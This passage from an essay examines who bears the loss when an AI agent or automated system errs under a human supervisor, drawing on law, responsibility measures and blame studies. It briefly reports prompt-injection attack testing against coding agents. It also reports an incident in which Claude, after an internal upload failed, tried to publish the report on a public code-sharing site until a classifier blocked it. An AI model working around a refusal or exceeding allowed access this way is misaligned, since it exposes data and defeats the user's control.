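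Her card company may not help either. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but a purchase isn't unauthorised if she gave the buyer authority to use the card. OpenAI promises that Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. Requiring her fingerprint to confirm a purchase prevents unwanted ones, but it would also make a purchase she approved carelessly difficult to call unauthorised.

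She has a good argument against the developer about the agent's design. The developer sold her an agent that works while she is away, so it could easily foresee that she would miss a ten-second notice, and it could have given her longer because a dishwasher can wait an hour. But American negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss, so she would probably have to rely on consumer-protection law or her contract with the developer, which may limit what she can recover.

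The fourth row describes prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks on coding agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review, which OpenAI has since updated. Results like these could help a court judge what protection was reasonably available when the agent made the purchase.

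Now suppose the agent deletes a folder instead, so there is no seller who might accept a return. If the folder held the user's family photographs, she bears the loss unless she can hold the developer liable. If it held a client's records, the client would probably sue her first, and AB 316 would bar her from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. She could still blame the ten-second countdown and ask the court to assign the developer part of the fault. In most versions of this example, the user is likely to bear the loss first, even though the countdown gave her almost no chance to prevent it.

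### A delay before acting or an undo period afterwards

A longer countdown would help. With ten minutes' notice, her chance of seeing the message rises to a third, and with thirty minutes she is sure to see it. But a longer countdown would also delay correct actions. An agent that waits ten minutes before each of forty steps takes nearly seven hours longer to finish the job.

An undo period lets the agent act at once and takes extra time only when something goes wrong. EU law already provides one for most online purchases, generally giving consumers 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The right excludes food that spoils quickly, so it wouldn't have helped with the eggs. Some features that look like undo are really delays, such as Gmail's "Undo Send", which holds a message for up to 30 seconds because Google can't retrieve it once it reaches another company's server.

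Undoing an action also doesn't repair the harm done in the meantime. If an agent deletes a shop's customer database at noon and the owner restores it at six, she has still lost an afternoon's sales. But designers can make many actions easier to reverse. Moving a folder to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting it takes little more than storage space, and gives the user a month to cancel instead of ten seconds. Undo then works for most mistakes, and the agent can ask for approval before the few actions that nobody can reverse. Last-minute concert tickets with no refunds remain a problem, because they may sell out while the agent waits for approval. The user would have to set a price limit in advance.

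A long undo period also makes it fairer to hold the user responsible. If she reads that her agent has bought the dishwasher, then measures her kitchen and lets the return period end, she has chosen to keep it.

Either method fails if the agent finds a way around the user's refusal. After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026, would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. The draft is a design position and gives users no legal rights. It would make a cancel button more reliable for someone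 who presses it, but would not help someone who doesn't, such as the woman who got the wrong dishwasher while on her walk.

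## How much the supervisor contributes, and how much people blame them

A supervisor can contribute almost nothing to what an automated system does and still get most of the blame when it goes wrong. Engineers have developed a way to calculate the supervisor's contribution, and psychologists have measured how much people blame her. The woman whose AI agent bought the wrong dishwasher had about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing its notice in time, yet she would probably have to bear the loss.

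### Contribution as unpredictability

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, based their measure on entropy, which describes how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, because you need the answer to one yes-or-no question to learn the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. If p is the probability of each possible result, and Σ means adding up over all of them, then

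entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's responsibility as the share of the uncertainty that remains once you know the machine's part:

responsibility = H(Z | machine) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final action, and H(Z) is its entropy. H(Z | machine) is the entropy that remains once the machine's measurements, conclusions and choice are known. The person is the only other source of uncertainty in the model, so the remaining entropy must come from them. Douer and Meyer call the result causal responsibility, which is separate from blame and liability.

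Suppose a machine chooses between two actions, each half the time, and its supervisor can switch either choice to the other. If she overrides 5 per cent of each, both actions still happen equally often, so H(Z) is 1 bit and

responsibility = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

| Share of choices she overrides | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
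| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the last row, a supervisor who reverses every choice scores 0 even though she has changed every outcome, because the machine's choice again predicts the outcome perfectly. The formula also ignores whether her overrides are any good. Someone who presses the key at random 5 per cent of the time scores 0.29, the same as someone who presses it equally often but corrects a real mistake each time.

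In cancel designs, the supervisor's score also depends on which occasions are counted. Suppose the dam program decides to open a gate at 1 per cent of its checks, and the engineer cancels 5 per cent of those openings. Over all the checks, her score is about 0.04. But if you count only the occasions when the program decides to open a gate, its choice never varies, so all the uncertainty comes from her and her score is 1. The formula doesn't determine which count is right, and in a lawsuit her lawyer would prefer the first and the program's maker the second.

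### What a score of zero can hide

Douer and Meyer applied their formula to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. Its operator has separate evidence and makes the final decision. They assumed she is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the weapon is. If the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, her responsibility falls below 20 per cent, because she should nearly always follow it. If it is three times as good, her responsibility is close to zero. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore make very little difference to the outcome, even when that person has full authority to refuse.

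Douer and Meyer also found that an approval design and a cancel design can give the same score. In both, the operator decides whether the weapon fires, and the designs differ only in whether she must act to fire it or to stop it. This result depends on the model leaving out time, a simplification they acknowledge. An operator with two seconds to decide may want to stop the weapon but not manage to in time, and under a cancel design it will then fire.

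A score calculated from what actually happened can capture these failures, but not their causes. A supervisor who never changes the outcome scores 0 whether she checks every case and agrees, always presses the key too late, or ignores the machine, even though the law treats these cases very differently.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. They had 60 students act as factory inspectors, accepting or rejecting items shown as rectangles on a screen. Defective items were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed a computer's verdict on each item. The task was easier for half the students, and every student worked with both an accurate computer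 and a less accurate one.

The table compares three kinds of responsibility. The calculated figure is the responsibility a perfectly rational student would have had, the measured figure comes from the students' actual choices, and the felt figure is the students' own rating from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Computer | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
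| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was least accurate for students who had the hard task and an accurate computer. They should have left nearly everything to the computer, but they relied too much on their own judgment. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light. A supervisor can therefore raise her contribution score by making worse decisions, so a high score is not a reason to praise her.

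The students judged their own contribution fairly well, although their opinion of the computer influenced their ratings more than their actions did. They rated another person in the same position about as responsible as themselves.

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two accurate computers, one of which was so cautious that it flagged 65 per cent of intact items as defective. The students' measured responsibility was 85 per cent with the cautious computer and 43 per cent with the other. This makes sense because the person has to sort out the false alarms. But the sessions were short and involved no physical danger, and each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so we can learn little from them about supervisors who have to hurry.

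### The milk that went down the drain

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the formula to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator then presses the button, he ruins the milk.

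Each tank empties 4.8 times a day, so the operators get 144 correct alerts a day and one false alert a month. The operator could walk to the tank and look inside, but this takes 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production. Ruining a tank costs 5,040 shekels on average. Even if the operator suspects that the alert is false, the chance that he is right is only about 0.2 per cent, so

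expected cost of flushing = 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

expected cost of checking = 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

He should therefore always press the button. If he does, the sensor completely determines what he does and his calculated responsibility is zero.

The researchers then told five employees about an operator who, during a busy shift, obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor considered him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. In another story, an operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found the tank empty after all. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but three still held him responsible for the delay, so operators in this factory could apparently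 be blamed whether or not they trusted the sensor.

Five people are too few to prove a general tendency, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. The managers' view also had some basis, because the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the false alert, and the operator could have avoided the loss by calling him. But nobody could reasonably expect the operator to call about each of 144 alerts a day to catch one mistake a month. The factory could more easily have displayed the time of the last filling next to the alert. This would have helped the operator recognise the unusual case, which the average probability of a false alert doesn't show.

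### From an average to a single accident

The original formula needs many repeated cases, whereas a court usually has to judge one accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that nobody can calculate it from a single event, because one event does not show how often the person would have acted differently. They propose two other measures. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable her action was:

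reasonableness = e^(value of her action) ÷ e^(value of the best action)

Each action's value is its average payoff given what the operator knew at the time. In the paper's example, a machine raises an alert but the operator's own evidence points strongly the other way. The chance of a real problem is 72 per cent based on the alert alone, 1 per cent based on her evidence alone, and 8 per cent based on both. Ignoring the alert gains 7.6 points on average and acting on it loses 8.4, so she ignores it. There turns out to be a problem, but she still gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1. About 79 per cent of the information came from her, so she can be largely responsible for a decision in the causal sense without being at fault for it.

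This is much closer to what a court does, and it resists hindsight in the same way as the Hand formula. But the exact score means less than it appears to, because it depends on the scale used for the values. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.75 points, choosing the worse one scores 0.78. If you write the same values as 100 and 97.5, it scores 0.08.

The measure also misses prior fault. A supervisor watching football has seen no danger, so doing nothing is the best choice given the information she has, and she scores 1. To identify her fault, a court would have to apply the test to her earlier decision to watch the match, and it would still need to establish causation.

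Douer and Meyer hope such measures will help courts divide responsibility between people and machines. The measures could support an expert's evidence about what a supervisor was able to change. But a jury's percentages, such as the 67 and 33 per cent in the Benavides case, also reflect how carelessly each side behaved, which entropy does not measure.

### When the human and the machine both fail

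Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people assign blame for a crash, using short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

In a missed intervention, the main driver keeps going towards the pedestrian and the backup fails to swerve. In a mistaken intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup steers into someone. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. The table shows the averages for missed interventions in their first study, which had 786 American participants.

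| Main driver | Backup | Blame for main driver | Blame for backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The third row describes a cancel design, much like Tesla's Autopilot. The machine's blame was 57.2 when it had a human backup, compared with 68.0 for the machines in the all-machine car (the average of the last row's two figures). The machine made the same mistake in both stories.

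The human's blame, on the other hand, hardly depended on the machine. A human backup got 72.7 points of blame alongside a machine and 74.0 alongside another human. People were more lenient with the machine because a human was there, but they did not shift its share of the blame onto the human.

Participants were not lenient toward the machine when it alone was at fault. A machine that wrongly steered into a pedestrian got 83.9 points, and a human who did so got 86.9. The machine's advantage also disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The effect therefore seems limited to cases where both drivers clearly make a mistake. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so a low opinion of machines does not explain the effect, and the researchers leave the cause open.

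In the second study, being asked to supervise more than doubled the blame. A human backup who did not intervene got 70.2 points, while a person in a fully autonomous car, who had no part in the driving, got 32.6. But the stories did not include a supervisor who ran out of time. Participants read that the backup decided not to intervene, so they had good reason to think she could have.

### A driver who could not take over

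Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, came closer to this question. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each of them one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car suddenly asks her to take over, she fails, and it crashes. The stories differed in what she was doing beforehand:

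- paying attention
- using the car's entertainment system for a few seconds
- using it for several minutes
- letting her mind wander for a few seconds
- letting her mind wander for several minutes.

Participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able she was to take control, then how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash. They rated her about 31 points out of 100 less aware when she was distracted, and they understood that a less aware driver is less able to take control. But how able they thought she was had no significant effect on how responsible they held her. They blamed her about 10 points more when she was distracted than when she was attentive, and they didn't blame the manufacturer more when she was less able to respond.

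Ability may still have had a small effect, since a result that isn't significant doesn't rule one out. By the researchers' estimate, a driver who seems 50 points less able might get at most about 12 points less blame. That would be a modest reduction for someone who could hardly have prevented the crash.

Some of this blame is easier to defend than the researchers suggest. If Robyn was unable to respond because she had spent several minutes on the entertainment system, that was her own doing, as Decina's inability was when he chose to drive, and it would be strange to blame her less for it. Blame is harder to defend if her mind wandered, since people don't choose to lose concentration on a long, dull drive. Participants blamed her about as much for that as for using the entertainment system. The law would probably treat the two differently, at least when a court decides whether her conduct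 was bad enough for a criminal conviction.

Other research finds that control does affect how much people blame the human. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites Zhai and colleagues, who found that people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Beckers and colleagues mention studies in which people shifted blame to the car or its maker when the car had no pedals, steering wheel or override button.

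People seem to consider whether somebody has a button, but much less whether she had a real chance to press it, which would reconcile these findings. If so, a manufacturer could reduce the blame it gets by adding an override that hardly anybody can use in time. This is a guess, because none of these experiments told participants how many seconds the driver had. Participants might well be more forgiving if they read that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact than if they read only that the driver was distracted.

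### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, had already seen this pattern in real accidents. She named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator similarly absorbs the blame.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and early accounts focused on their error.

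Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but they also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally did it. Elish and Tim Hwang also reviewed the legal history of automation in American aviation and found that the law went on treating the pilot as the responsible person while machines took over more and more of the flying.

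These cases support Elish's account of how an investigation can begin with the last person who touched the controls. They are weaker evidence that the technology escapes blame altogether, because the presidential commission on Three Mile Island also criticised the operators' training, the control room and the regulator. Elish chose her examples to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Neither crew was as short of time as an Uber or Patriot operator, but they didn't understand what the machine was doing. The valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for more than two hours, and the pilots had over four minutes.

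The main reply to Elish is that supervisors know what they are taking on. Many of Beckers's participants wrote that the driver had chosen to use an automated car, that its manual told her to stay alert, and that she should have expected it to fail at some point. This is a good argument for blaming a driver who watches a film at the wheel. It is less persuasive for a driver whose mind wanders, because a person can agree to pay attention without knowing how badly people concentrate after an hour with nothing to do. The manufacturer is much more likely to know this. The reply also fits a car buyer better than an employee who has to supervise whatever machine her employer gives her.

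### Responsibility limited by ability

Beckers and colleagues judge how much blame is proportionate to what a supervisor can do using a principle from Frank Flemisch, an engineer who studies how people and machines share control, and his co-authors. Under this principle, a person's responsibility for controlling a machine should not exceed her ability to control it. If the automation reduces her ability, some of the responsibility should pass to the automation, which in practice means its manufacturer.

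The principle works well as advice to designers. A company that wants to hold a driver responsible for the next ten seconds has to make sure she can use them. If it can't, it should give her more time or take on the task itself, as British law requires of self-driving cars until the transition period ends.

It is harder to apply after an accident. Beckers and colleagues found that many participants rated Robyn's responsibility higher than her ability. But the two ratings measure different things, and a point may not mean the same on both scales. The researchers present the comparison only as a rough picture.

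When you measure ability matters even more. As in *Decina*, you have to look back to a time when the driver could still have avoided becoming helpless. If her attention faded without her noticing, there may have been no such time.

### Where the blame for an AI goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what happens when the law does not allow people to blame the machine. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases about generative AI. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. In another, it leaked an author's unpublished manuscript after an editor used the AI. Participants first learned the legal tests for fault, then divided the fault by percentage between the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

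The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked for a new division. Three participants who had given identical answers in the manuscript case redistributed the AI's 15 per cent in very different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New answer of the first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
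| New answer of the second | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New answer of the third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share roughly in proportion, and the third moved blame from the company to the victim and the user. Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent gave the victim or the user more blame than before, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. Only 27 per cent went beyond a proportional increase, as the third participant did. Which figure is right depends on whether you think a company should answer for everything its AI does.

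The user's share rose in about half of these answers, which suggests that people may also blame someone who fails to stop her agent. But most of the users in these stories had been careless themselves, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people judge a user who only failed to cancel an action.

The study does give some reason to doubt that people ignore a party's ability to prevent harm. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was capable of preventing it. The more of these conditions a party met, the more fault participants tended to assign it. This held in 84 per cent of the comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. The result combines duty and capability, so it does not show the effect of either alone. Still, people may give more weight to what somebody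 could have done when they are asked about it directly than when they only read about a crash.

### What these ratings can predict about juries

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too easy on carmakers when a human and a machine both made mistakes, and recommended national safety rules instead of leaving the problem to lawsuits. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology. The Benavides verdict fits this prediction only partly, since the jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault but ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

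A jury might depart from the ratings for several reasons. In Awad's study, participants could give both drivers 80 points, but a jury that divides fault has to make its percentages add up to 100. Jurors also hear evidence over days or weeks, including from experts who can explain how long it takes to regain control of a car, while Beckers's participants heard no such evidence. Jurors then discuss the case with one another, and a judge tells them to decide whether the driver was careless and whether that carelessness caused the harm. If the cancel window was too short for anyone to use, they should find that her carelessness did not cause the harm, even if they strongly disapprove of her.

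Instructions don't remove every outside influence on how people divide fault. Some American states refuse all compensation to a victim who bears half the fault or more. Nguyen and colleagues told some participants about rules like this and showed them how their percentages would turn into money. Few changed their answers enough to alter who would get paid. One of those few lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries in states with a similar cut-off were less likely to assign victims more than 50 per cent of the fault. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not be the cause.

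People's views on who is to blame can also differ from their views on who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and co-authors in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore assign a machine little blame and still expect its developer to pay a large amount.

The ratings may be most useful for understanding cases that never reach a jury. Vasquez pleaded guilty, and many civil claims settle, so lawyers often have to guess how a jury would react. If both sides expect jurors to blame the supervisor, she has a reason to accept a worse deal, even if she has a good defence based on how little time she had to intervene.

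At trial, her lawyer could ask the judge to have the jurors decide separately, before they assign any percentages, when she could have known of the danger and whether a careful person could still have prevented the harm. The answers of Nguyen's participants suggest this might help, but nobody has yet shown that it would change a verdict.
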